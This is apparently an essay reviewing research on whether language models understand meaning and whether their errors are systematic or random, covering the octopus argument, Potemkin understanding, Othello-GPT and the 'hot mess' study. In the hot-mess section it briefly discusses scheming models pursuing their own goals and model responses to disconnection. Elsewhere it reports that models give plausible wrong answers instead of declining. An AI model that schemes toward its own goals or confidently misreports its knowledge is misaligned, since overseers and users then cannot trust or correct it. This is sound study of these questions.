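If all three are true, a system trained only to predict text can't learn meaning, however much text it gets.

Bender and Koller's definition of meaning works better for physical objects, such as coconuts, than for mathematics. They allow that people can also talk about abstract worlds, such as bank accounts. But textbooks state the rules for prime numbers in full, so a reader who has only text isn't missing anything comparable to never having seen a coconut.

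A stronger objection to the claim that text contains only expressions is that people write about the world, so facts about the world affect which words follow which. Bender and Koller accept that the octopus learns a reflection of what A and B mean, but reply that this is not enough, because people keep having new things to say and the octopus would need to memorise infinitely many replies. But memorising is not the only way to deal with new sentences, just as someone who has learned to add can work out sums they haven't memorised.

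Bender and Koller defend the third premise with an example in which a developer trains a model on all public Java code, without showing it what any program does, and then asks it for a program's output. They argue that this test would be ridiculous. Yet public code includes unit tests, which are short checks that state what a function should return for a given input. Bender and Koller answer that a developer would have to equip the model to recognise these tests. This reply is weak, because a model can predict the next token of a unit test better if it computes what the function returns, and nobody has to tell it what a unit test is.

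Bender and Koller also had GPT-2, a model from 2019, complete "Three plus five equals" five times. It never produced "eight", and they argued that the problem was beyond "any pure LM". This prediction soon failed, because GPT-3, which came out in 2020 and had also learned only by predicting text, could add two-digit numbers almost perfectly after seeing a few examples. One could respond that correct sums don't require a grasp of meaning. Bender and Koller consider a similar response about translation. They concede that if a system learned to translate accurately without any paired texts, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but they add that such translation might then not require understanding. If critics respond to every success this way, their argument becomes impossible to refute, and understanding explains less and less of what people do with language.

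Bender and Koller also exempt systems that learn from text combined with photographs or with signs of whether communication succeeded. Today's leading assistants learn from images, people's ratings and the results of running code, so the argument doesn't directly apply to these assistants. But extra data doesn't guarantee a humanlike grasp of concepts. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) compared how models and people describe abstract concepts and found a large gap that training on images did not close.

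### Stochastic parrots

The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues. Much of the paper covers other problems with large models, such as their energy use and the biases in their training data. It also argues that a model strings words together according to how they usually combine, without reference to meaning, and that any meaning comes from the reader.

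The argument's first premise is that the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. Its second is that a system without this experience has no intention to communicate and no model of the world or of its reader.

The first premise is a fair description of pretraining. It is less accurate for chatbots, because post-training rewards them for responding to what readers want, although this is still very different from a conversation between friends.

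The main objection to the second premise is that a model's training history doesn't settle what it computes. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) point out that predicting the next word can be a reasoning task. A model can use logic to continue "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is". It may fail to learn logic from such examples, but nothing about next-word prediction prevents it from doing so. They also note that explaining a model's output in terms of matrix multiplication doesn't show that it isn't reasoning, just as explaining a person's behavior in terms of neurons doesn't show that they aren't thinking.

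They think explaining a model's behavior by its training is more convincing in other cases. If a model describes having conscious experiences, its training on human descriptions of experience plausibly explains why, without assuming that it has any. But researchers can look inside a model to investigate whether it represents the world.

### The argument from failure

According to the argument from mistakes, anyone who understands X would not fail at Y, a closely related task, so a model that fails at Y does not understand X.

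Grzankowski and colleagues compare this to a student who does well on a tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's. The tutor would reasonably suspect that the student had cheated or memorised the answers. In their version of the argument, however, a failure lowers our confidence that a model has an ability but doesn't prove that the ability is missing.

The weaker version is easier to defend because people who understand something still make mistakes with it. In an old riddle, a father dies in a car crash and a surgeon refuses to operate on the injured son, saying "that boy is my son". The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Models have repeated this answer even when the riddle was changed so that the mother died. People also respond to a familiar pattern without checking the details when they answer "two" to the question of how many animals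 of each kind Moses took on the ark, and nobody concludes that they can't reason. Chang and Bergen suggest that many weaknesses of pretrained models come from applying a learned pattern too broadly or too narrowly, which would mean that the models have learned something real but misapply it.

How much a failure should count depends on how likely it would be if the model did understand. Suppose we start with a 50% estimate that a model understands addition. If a model with that understanding would fail a test 10% of the time, and a model without it 90% of the time, then one failure should lower our estimate to 10%. But if the numbers are formatted so confusingly that even a model with the understanding would fail 80% of the time, a failure should lower our estimate only to 47%.

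It is also hard to say which tasks count as closely related. If two tasks differ only in the names of the characters, a model may pass both by memorising, but if they differ more, the second may require another ability, as counting letters does for a model that receives words as tokens.

The claimed failure also needs checking. *The Illusion of Thinking* counted unsolved river-crossing puzzles as failures even though some had no solution. Many other failures were real but have since disappeared, as Queen and Zou found. Arguments based on those failures apply at most to older models.

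### Competence and performance

Psychologists have long dealt with a similar problem in studies of infants and animals by distinguishing competence, what a system knows or can do in principle, from performance, what it does on a particular occasion. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) argues that researchers should apply the same distinction to machines.

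Infants apparently know more about gravity than their handling of toys suggests. They drop toys without seeming to expect them to fall, but poor motor control could explain this. To remove that obstacle, psychologists showed infants puppet shows in which objects either rested on a surface or floated in mid-air. The infants looked longer at the floating objects, as if surprised.

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe three obstacles that can hide a language model's competence:

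- **Extra demands of the task.** When researchers ask a model whether "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied" is the better sentence, it often does worse than when they simply compare the probabilities it gives the two sentences. The question tests the ability to make explicit judgments about grammar as well as grammar itself.
- **Too little computation.** One experimental model had to complete a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because something was "too big". With few internal steps, it favored "jars". With more steps, it favored "glow sticks".
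- **Interference.** Small networks trained on clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 = 2, learned a general method but kept making mistakes until further training removed the answers they had memorised earlier.

A defender of a model can always suggest that a hidden obstacle caused a failure. This explanation is reasonable if the defender names the obstacle and predicts what will happen when a tester removes it, but it becomes an excuse if the defender answers each failed prediction by suggesting another obstacle.

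A dispute about analogies shows how such a test could work. Models did well on puzzles that involved continuing a pattern of letters, but did worse when researchers shuffled the alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell took this as evidence that models lack a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which models do badly. If they are right, a model that can run code to do the counting should solve the puzzles, and a failure would count against their explanation.

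Too much help can also make a test uninformative. If someone uses a calculator to do a sum, the answer doesn't show whether they can add on their own. In the analogy puzzles, the code should therefore do only the counting and leave the model to find the pattern.

Removing obstacles sometimes confirms that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees raised among people don't learn to speak, but that could be because of their vocal tracts, so researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky. He learned some words and short phrases but not the grammar. Firestone gives a similar example from image-recognition networks, which struggled to judge whether two shapes were the same. The task was simple, it offered only two answers, and blurry vision could not explain the failure. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network didn't do significantly better than chance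 after a million. Another test might still reveal the ability, but few other explanations for the failure remain.

The same standard should apply to models and people. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) warns against "anthropofabulation", the habit of measuring other minds against an idealised picture of human ability. It would be unfair to blame a person's grammatical slips on tiredness but treat a model's slips as proof that it has no grammar. A critic can reply that the human excuse has independent support from what psychologists know about the limits of memory and attention. *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning* (2023) argues that there is no equally straightforward explanation for models' systematic language errors. The obstacles that Millière and Rathkopf list partly answer this objection, but someone still has to show that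 one of them caused the failure in question.

### Potemkin understanding

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct attempt to measure shallow understanding. The name comes from Potemkin villages, which were facades with nothing behind them. In the paper's opening example, GPT-4o correctly explains an ABAB rhyme scheme, fails to complete a poem in that scheme, and then recognises that its own line doesn't rhyme.

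The theory behind the study is that exams work for people because people tend to misunderstand a concept in only a few ways. Someone who thinks a haiku's lines have five, eight and five syllables, instead of five, seven and five, will get every haiku wrong in the same way. A few well-chosen questions, which Mancoridis and colleagues call a keystone, can therefore show whether a person understands the concept. If models misunderstand concepts in ways that people don't, they can pass the keystone questions and still fail elsewhere, so a human exam is not a valid test of their understanding.

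The researchers used a correct definition as the keystone. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were right. They then tested whether models that had defined a concept correctly could recognise examples of it, write an example that met extra conditions, and edit a text so that it did or didn't fit the concept. In a separate test, they asked models to write examples and non-examples of each concept, then classify their own answers.

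The table gives the percentage of wrong answers in the first three tests, and the percentage of cases in the last test where a model's responses contradicted each other.

| Model | Recognising | Writing | Editing | Disagreeing with itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 29 | 43 | 36 | 10 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25 | 23 | 29 | 31 |
| GPT-4o | 27 | 38 | 35 | 32 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27 | 41 | 43 | 5 |
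| DeepSeek-V3 | 29 | 38 | 36 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24 | 39 | 52 | 2 |
| Qwen2-VL | 33 | 62 | 52 | 7 |

The paper's own figures for recognising and self-disagreement are twice as high, because it rescales them so that 1 means no better than chance. Its headline rate of 0.55 for recognising examples therefore means that about 28% of the answers were wrong. A critical post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that the doubling makes the results look worse. (The post then halves the rates for writing and editing too, which the paper had not doubled, and so makes the models look better than they were.)

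The post's more important objection is to the keystone, because students can memorise a definition and pass an exam without being able to use the concept. Many who have learned Archimedes' principle can't work out what happens to a pool's water level when someone moves an anvil from a floating canoe to the pool floor. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that no human would produce the models' combinations of right and wrong answers. But they didn't give the test to any people, and instead offer examples of mistakes that people who understand the concept supposedly wouldn't make. This matters because the study's main claim is that the models' misunderstandings differ from human ones.

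A stricter keystone, which required several correct uses of a concept as well as a definition, improved results only modestly. But a model counted as understanding the concept only if it then answered ten more questions correctly, and a model that was right 90% of the time would get all ten right only 35% of the time.

Some of the tasks are also less clear-cut than a rhyme scheme. For psychology, models judged whether posts from a Reddit forum about overreacting showed a particular bias, and the correct answer was the majority view of three psychologists. One game-theory instruction seems impossible to follow. It asks for a symmetric game in which no payoff appears twice, but in a symmetric game two players who choose the same strategy get the same payoff. That instruction could affect at most seven of the 224 written examples, so it can't explain the overall result.

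In another automated test, models wrote new questions, answered them, wrote deliberately flawed answers as well, and graded both kinds of answer. The reported rate of 0.62 corresponds to wrong or inconsistent grading in 31% of cases. In some of these cases, the model used the concept correctly and made its mistake in grading. In the paper's example, Claude correctly works out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, but then does not accept its own answer.

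Even with these problems, error rates of 23% or more after a correct definition suggest a real gap between defining a concept and using it. Zhang (2025), in *Comprehension Without Competence*, describes a similar gap in arithmetic and logic, and argues that it arises because the architecture of language models separates stating a principle from carrying it out. Comparing the two DeepSeek models casts doubt on this as a complete explanation. They share an architecture, but R1, which had further training in reasoning, gave inconsistent answers less often than V3 and made fewer mistakes in recognising game-theory examples (9% against 24%). However, R1 was worse at editing, so reasoning didn't close the gap in general.

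All seven models date from 2024 or January 2025, and there seems to be no published rerun on newer ones. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025), from the same period, found better results in law, testing 13 models on legal rules in five experiments. The models' judgments depended on both a rule's wording and its purpose, even when the researchers changed the phrasing of the cases, the instructions and the response scale. A test of understanding should check for this pattern, in which answers change when a relevant detail changes and stay the same when an irrelevant one does.

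### Do models represent the world?

If language models learned only which words go together, their internal activity shouldn't contain anything like a map of what the words describe. The best-known evidence that it can contain one comes from the board game Othello. For *Emergent World Representations* (2023), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small network, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves such as "E3, D3, C4". The network never received a board or the rules, so, like the octopus, it had to predict the next message about something it had never seen.

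A network trained on Othello games learned to predict legal moves almost perfectly, including in games that started with an opening the researchers had removed from its training data. A probe classified each square as empty, black or white from the network's activity, with errors on about 2% of squares. The same kind of probe made errors on about a quarter of squares for an untrained network.

To test whether the network used this information, the researchers changed its activity to represent a different board. The network's predictions changed to moves that were legal on the new board, even when no legal game could have produced that board. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that a simpler probe works if it labels discs as "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white.

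Othello-GPT contradicts the general claim that a system can't learn about a world from sequences of symbols alone. But Othello is an unusually favourable case, since the moves fully determine the board, while an ordinary conversation leaves out most of the situation it is about. Othello-GPT also can't point to a real Othello board, so it has learned the structure of the game without the link to physical objects that Bender and Koller consider essential.

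Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, report evidence on the other side. They trained a model on the paths of planets in simulated solar systems, and it learned to predict future positions accurately. They then trained it further to predict the forces on the planets and searched for a formula that matched its predictions. If the model had learned Newton's law, the formula should have depended on the two masses and the square of the distance between them. The formula they found made no physical sense and changed when they used a different sample of solar systems.

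Something similar happened with Othello. Models trained to reconstruct the board sometimes produced an incorrect board that allowed the same legal next moves as the correct one. The models had apparently learned the distinctions that helped them predict moves and neglected some of the others.

These findings are compatible with the Othello-GPT results. A network can represent the state of a game and use it without having a general theory that carries over to new tasks. Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits accurately decades before Isaac Newton explained them with gravity, and it would be odd to conclude that Kepler understood nothing about the planets. But his laws of planetary motion would not have helped him predict the path of a cannonball. The orbit model's understanding is shallow in this sense, since it is good enough for the predictions the model was trained on but doesn't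 extend to closely related questions.

Some philosophers think that features inside language models resemble human concepts. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) discusses a feature in Claude that represents the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers strengthened it, Claude described itself as the bridge. This was wrong, but a representation can be wrong only if it is supposed to represent something. According to the paper, training can give a feature this purpose, because training keeps the features that help a model predict. A misapplied concept may therefore be evidence that a model has the concept, though perhaps a poor version of it.

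### Proving theorems and miscounting mugs

On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem that had been open since the late 1970s. The theorem concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. A computer can calculate the determinant quickly even for large tables. The proofs show that there is no similarly efficient way to calculate the permanent using only additions and multiplications. In the blog post *VP ≠ VNP*, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called this the most important result in the field so far that year. Scott Aaronson reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks every step.

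This success is difficult to explain as parroting, because the models couldn't have copied a proof that didn't exist. The result also doesn't depend on a generous reader, as the octopus's reply about the catapult did, because Lean accepts a proof only if each step follows. Most people would say that a mathematician who could find such a proof and explain it understands the subject. Bender and Koller could still say that a proof requires only manipulating symbols, but mathematicians also prove theorems by working with symbols.

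Models of the same generation also miscount objects in pictures, such as mugs. This would count against their understanding of mathematics only if counting objects were closely related to proving theorems about the permanent. The two are closely related for people, in the sense that nobody learns advanced mathematics without first learning to count, but the connection is weaker for models. Most of the wrong answers in Humanity's First Exam came from errors of visual perception, and a mathematician with blurred vision could make the same errors.

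The proof of VP ≠ VNP and the family score on Humanity's First Exam also come from different kinds of test. A published proof shows what a system can do at its best, because a checker can discard any number of failed attempts. The family score requires 16 correct answers out of 16. The proof doesn't show that models are reliable even within mathematics, where ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra settled far fewer conjectures than it had forecast.

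### Absent, partial or local understanding

Some researchers conclude that language models don't understand anything. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes several versions of this view. Goddu and colleagues, for example, argue that models produce language without grasping meaning or truth. Yildirim and Paul accept that models have "instrumental knowledge", statistical connections that support useful predictions, but deny that they have humanlike conceptual understanding.

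This view is hard to assess unless its proponents specify what a system with understanding could do that a system without it could not. If there is no such difference, a model's failures and successes are not evidence either way. Bender and Koller avoid this problem by predicting that the octopus's use of language will eventually differ from that of someone who knows what the words refer to. Their version is more useful because it can be tested, and progress in arithmetic since GPT-2 is evidence against at least part of it.

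Others hold that understanding comes in degrees. Grzankowski and colleagues defend the modest view that people can reasonably say a model knows or believes something, if knowing and believing don't require consciousness. A model could then understand a concept partly, as a student does halfway through a course. This view fits models' steady improvement on many tests, but it can suggest that understanding has a single depth.

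A theory from education offers a way to test whether a model's understanding can be described by its depth. *Do LLMs Exhibit Coherent Knowledge Structures in Mathematical Reasoning?* (2026) starts from the principle that a learner who has mastered a concept has also mastered its prerequisites. A model that could solve quadratic equations but not the simpler equations they depend on would violate this principle. Calling its understanding "70% deep" would then do little to help us predict which questions it could answer.

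The view that understanding is local to a domain fits the evidence best. In the Potemkin study, Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote no acceptable game-theory examples, but more than 80% of its literary and psychological examples were acceptable, though there were only about ten examples in each field. Othello-GPT represents the board well enough to play legally, while the orbit model predicts positions without learning about forces. This view also allows for degrees of understanding within a domain.

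One weakness of claiming that a model understands a limited domain is that a defender can redraw the domain to exclude each failure a critic finds, until the model "understands" exactly the questions it answers correctly. To avoid this, researchers would need to define the domain before the test, use new questions from all parts of it, and see whether success on some questions predicts success on the rest.

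## Whether errors at the edge of ability are systematic or random

A model's success on some questions can predict its success on others only if its failures follow a pattern. Statisticians divide error into two parts that need different remedies: bias, which repeats from one attempt to the next, and variance, which changes.

### One question, asked ten times

Suppose three models each answer the question about Australia's capital ten times.

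| Ten answers | Error | Bias² | Variance | Variance as a share of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0% |
| Canberra 4, Sydney 2, Melbourne 2, Perth 1, Brisbane 1 | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.37 | 62% |
| Sydney 7, Canberra 3 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 30% |

The error is the share of wrong answers. In this version of the calculation, the variance is half the chance that two answers drawn at random from the ten, with replacement, differ. The squared bias is the error minus the variance.

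A model that always answers "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia is easy to predict, and a developer who notices the mistake can fix it with a single correction. Another model might name five different cities over many attempts, with the right one most often. Nobody can predict its next answer, but taking the most common answer will usually fix the error. If a model answers "Sydney" seven times in ten and "Canberra" the other three, however, the same method lowers its accuracy from 30% to almost zero.

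Systems that rely on voting therefore need strong assumptions. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), a proposal for making business software more reliable, assumes that errors are independent, that each attempt is more likely to be right than wrong, and that wrong attempts don't converge on the same answer. Under these assumptions, if each attempt has a 10% chance of error, the majority of five attempts is wrong only 0.9% of the time. These assumptions often fail at the edge of a model's ability. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026), voting made two small models less accurate on most problems in a set of graduate-level science questions. The Qwen model is the more convincing case because it scored 34% on a single attempt, while the Llama model scored 27%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

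It can also be predictable which questions a model will get wrong, even when its wrong answers are random. A model that doesn't know someone's birthday may give a different date each time, yet a tester can be nearly sure that the next date will be wrong too. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) found this kind of predictability even in easy mathematics problems built from templates. For each of three models, on one template each, a single value caused between 81% and 86% of the failures. In one case the value was one cup of water, which led the model to start converting cups into teaspoons, using 16 teaspoons per cup when a US cup holds 48. The errors of Claude Opus 5.5 and the best models on Humanity's First Exam were also concentrated in a few questions.

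*Do It Right! A Methodology for Successful NLP System Development* (2026) treats hallucinations as a third category of error, neither systematic nor random. This category seems unnecessary because hallucinations can be of either kind. A model that has learned a myth repeats it, which is a systematic error, while a birthday it invents varies randomly between attempts.

### The hot-mess study

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether a very capable AI that does something unintended would be consistently pursuing a wrong goal or would be a "hot mess", acting in ways that serve no goal. They measured the share of models' error that is variance, which they call error-incoherence, by dividing the total variance across a set of questions by the total error. The main results use a version of this measure based on logarithms of probabilities, but other versions gave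 similar results.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. The tasks included GPQA (graduate-level science), MMLU (general knowledge), SWE-bench (repairing real software) and questions about AI safety, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected. They generally collected at least 30 attempts per question. For GPQA and MMLU, they used ten sets of worked examples in the prompt, with three attempts per set. For SWE-bench, they recorded which of the project's tests each attempt passed.

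This design determines which errors count as random. If one set of worked examples triggers the same mistake every time and the other nine don't, the mistake adds to the variance, even though anyone who knew the prompt could predict it. With a single prompt and greedy sampling, nearly all the error would have counted as bias, because the answer would hardly ever change.

#### Longer reasoning, larger models

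Errors were more incoherent on questions where models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Those questions also tend to be harder, so Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. Errors in the longer half were more incoherent, although accuracy was about the same in both.

This doesn't show that longer reasoning causes scattered errors. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. A model may instead write more on attempts where its reasoning has gone wrong. The questions could also contribute, if a long argument can support nearly any of the options but a short one can support only one or two.

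As Qwen3 models grew, up to 32 billion parameters, their errors on easy MMLU questions became less incoherent. Their errors on the hardest questions became somewhat more incoherent, but this trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks came closer to the lowest point, but their bias fell faster than their variance, so variance made up a larger share of the remaining error.

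Error-incoherence, the share of total error due to variance, can rise even when random error falls. Suppose squared bias falls from 0.40 to 0.05 and variance from 0.20 to 0.10 in a larger model. Error-incoherence doubles from 33% to 67%, although random error halves and total error falls by three quarters.

When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers to each GPQA question, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers and bias stayed the same, as expected in theory. They note that this is often impractical for an agent acting in the world, because it can't undo each action and try again.

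#### Objections and replies

The blogger RobertM objected, in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, that the study switches between its technical measure of incoherence and the ordinary meaning of the word. On this measure, a broken model that gives the same answer to every question is perfectly coherent, while a model that is almost always right can be highly incoherent if its few errors are scattered. The second model could still pursue a harmful goal effectively.

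In one reply, the researchers conceded that the word had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. They also agreed that some of their writing had overstated what the results imply for superintelligence. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the researchers, still defended the study's relevance. He argued that a model scheming toward its own goal would fail consistently, so its errors would appear as bias. If a model's unintended behavior is mostly variance, its copies are less likely to pursue the same wrong goal. That argument is reasonable for the behavior the study measured, but most of the tasks were exam questions and software repairs, where a consistent error usually reflects a lack of ability and is little evidence about the model's goals.

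RobertM also argued that incoherence stayed the same or fell with size in most of the experiments. Sohl-Dickstein answered that two of the three settings in the paper's main comparison show a clear rise with intelligence. But one is the small-network experiment, and the other is a survey in which people ranked the intelligence and coherence of animals, organizations, famous people and AI models. Neither measures the errors of a working language model, so RobertM has the better case on size. Sohl-Dickstein's claim that incoherence rises with the length of a task has much stronger support.

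A third critique, *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, accepts the finding about length but argues that "incoherence" combines failures with different causes and fixes, so a high score shows that answers vary but not why they vary.

### Failures that the training text predicts

A theory of where models fail can be more useful than a measure of how much their answers vary. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) reasoned in *Embers of Autoregression* that a system trained to predict internet text should do better when the task, the input and especially the correct answer are common in that text, even if the task has nothing to do with probability.

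One test used a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% when it was improbable. The rule is the same in both cases, so a program that applied it would do equally well on both.

The researchers explain this as a conflict between the evidence in the prompt and the model's expectations about text. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a model decodes imperfectly, so that the letters favor the right sentence over a wrong one by only ten to one. If the wrong sentence is a hundred times as probable in ordinary text, the model will favor it by ten to one overall. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) develops a similar theory, in which a model can give a frequent "shortcut" answer instead of the one that the prompt supports.

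Accuracy also depended on how common the task was. A shift of 13 places is over 100 times as common online as a shift of 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a 13-place shift, but it decoded a 12-place shift of the same sentence as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet". It also correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit, but failed when the numbers were 7/5 and 31.

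The journal version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (2024), extended the tests to five models and 11 tasks. GPT-4 reversed a list of words correctly 97% of the time when the result was a probable sentence and 53% when it was improbable. The probability of the input had a smaller effect. McCoy and colleagues claim that improbable cases are harder for models, not that models can't do them.

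These errors are systematic in that the theory predicts which versions of a task will cause trouble and the direction in which answers will go wrong. For example, when asked to count 29 letters, GPT-4 answered 30, a much more common number. The theory doesn't predict every answer.

#### Reasoning models and later evidence

Training a model to reason weakened the effect but did not remove it. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), McCoy and colleagues repeated part of the study with o1-preview. The model's accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable.

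On the other hand, o1-preview was at first about as accurate on rare tasks as on common ones, perhaps because the tasks were too easy to reveal a difference. When the researchers made sorting harder by choosing words that all began with "i", the model did better at alphabetical order than at the rarer reverse order. It was almost perfect at forming acronyms from either the first or the second letter of each word, but it used far more reasoning tokens for the second letters. Token use can therefore reveal a weakness that accuracy scores miss.

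Rare words still cause errors in newer tests. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) tested how well models judge the grammar of sentences with more and less common words. On one passive construction, the average accuracy of six models on yes-or-no questions fell from 91% with common words to 76% with the rarest. But the effect depended on the construction and the method. When researchers compared the probabilities models gave to sentences with causative verbs, accuracy was 74% for both common and very rare words.

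Word frequency is also only part of the cause. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) examined cases where small open models chose a wrong answer although the right one could be recovered from their internal activity. Removing the part of that activity linked to word frequency restored the right answer in only 1.7% to 5.4% of failures, compared with 0.5% to 2.1% for a random change of the same size. The theory may still be right about which cases are harder, even though this correction rarely fixed them.

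#### When human difficulty is the guide

Users don't know how common each task is in the training text, so they tend to rely on how hard a task seems to them. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues tested whether this perceived difficulty predicts models' errors in *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable*, published in *Nature* in 2024. Questions that were easy for people were generally easier for models too, but even the larger models with more post-training had no range of easy questions where users could count on them to make no errors. These models also declined to answer less often than earlier ones and more often gave plausible wrong answers, which human checkers frequently missed. "Less reliable" in the title refers to these patterns, not to a drop in the number of correct answers.

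The finding about declining to answer no longer holds for every leading model. On AA-Omniscience, Gemini 4 Carbon rarely gives a false answer when it lacks the right one, although Claude Fable 5.2 does so more than half the time. The finding about easy questions has held up better, since even the best models of late 2026 still fail some questions on Humanity's First Exam.

### Whether different models make the same errors

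If errors were random, two models that both failed a question would often give different wrong answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using models' answers from two public leaderboards.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
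| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

When two models both got a question wrong, they agreed more often if they came from the same company or had the same architecture. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even across different companies and architectures. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

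Random choice is a low standard, however, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. If two people independently choose among three wrong options with chances of 60%, 30% and 10%, they will agree 46% of the time (0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01). Mistakes in the official answers would also raise agreement, especially among accurate models, which would tend to agree on the correct answer and be marked wrong. The figures therefore show that models' errors are far from random, but not how much of the similarity comes from the models and how much from the questions.

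*Shared Imagination* (2024) used questions with no true answer, so models could not agree simply by knowing the same facts. One model invented a concept, wrote a multiple-choice question about it and labelled one option correct. Thirteen models from four families chose that option 54% of the time on average, compared with 25% for random guessing among four options. This may be because models trained on similar text invent similar things. They may also recognise how a model tends to write a correct option, in which case the agreement would reflect shared habits of style more than similar inventions.

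Later studies also find that models tend to repeat one another's errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), three language models graded 84 cases in which another model had been confidently wrong. They repeated its error in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with about 121 expected. One possible explanation discussed in the study is that the grading instructions clearly supported an answer that the human label contradicted. If so, the models may have agreed more because they read the text the same way than because they shared a flaw.

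In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. This suggests that the models' errors were not independent, since a vote among 15 fairly accurate models with independent errors should easily have beaten the best of them. The paper's conclusion that the group "knows" the answer rests on weaker evidence, which is that at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. If 15 people guessed at random on four-option questions, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time.

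Shared errors make models less reliable at checking one another. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked their wrong answers as right when it would have made the same mistake. They also simulated a job market in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose independently at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm ranked applicants with a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none.

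### How errors add up in long tasks

Even rare random errors can ruin a long task. If a model completes each step correctly 99% of the time, and one mistake spoils the result, its chance of completing 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Its chance of success is about 50% for a task of 69 steps. With 99.9% accuracy per step, it has the same chance on a task of 693 steps, so a gain that looks negligible on a short test lets the model complete tasks ten times as long equally often.

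Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose that such slips in repetitive tasks like long arithmetic occur when small inaccuracies in the network's attention accumulate past a threshold, causing the model to write a wrong token. Their formula for accuracy has two adjustable numbers, which roughly represent the noise per step and the number of plausible wrong tokens. Its predictions matched the measured accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 on a variety of tasks, with some exceptions. If this is right, how often a model fails is predictable, even if nobody can say at which step.

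#### Is the failure rate constant?

The philosopher Toby Ord applied the same idea to METR's measurements of software agents. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposes that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that the task would take a person, much as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. The 50% time horizon is then the agent's half-life, and the 80% horizon should be about a third as long and the 99% horizon about one seventieth. GPT-5, with a 50% horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, would be 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person up to about two minutes.

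Ord has since changed his mind, concluding in 2026 that agents' failure rates "systematically decline as the task goes on" (quoted in Zhao 2026, *Within-task hazards of AI agents*). Zhao argues that the curve of success against task length can't show this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve.

Suppose that half of all tasks, whatever their length, have a half-life of ten minutes and the other half have one of ten hours. The failure rate is constant within each task, and the overall success rate is about 47% on one-hour tasks and 44% on two-hour tasks. If all tasks had the same constant failure rate, success would have fallen to 22% at two hours. The overall failure rate drops after the first hour because the agent has by then failed nearly all the hard tasks, and mostly easy ones remain.

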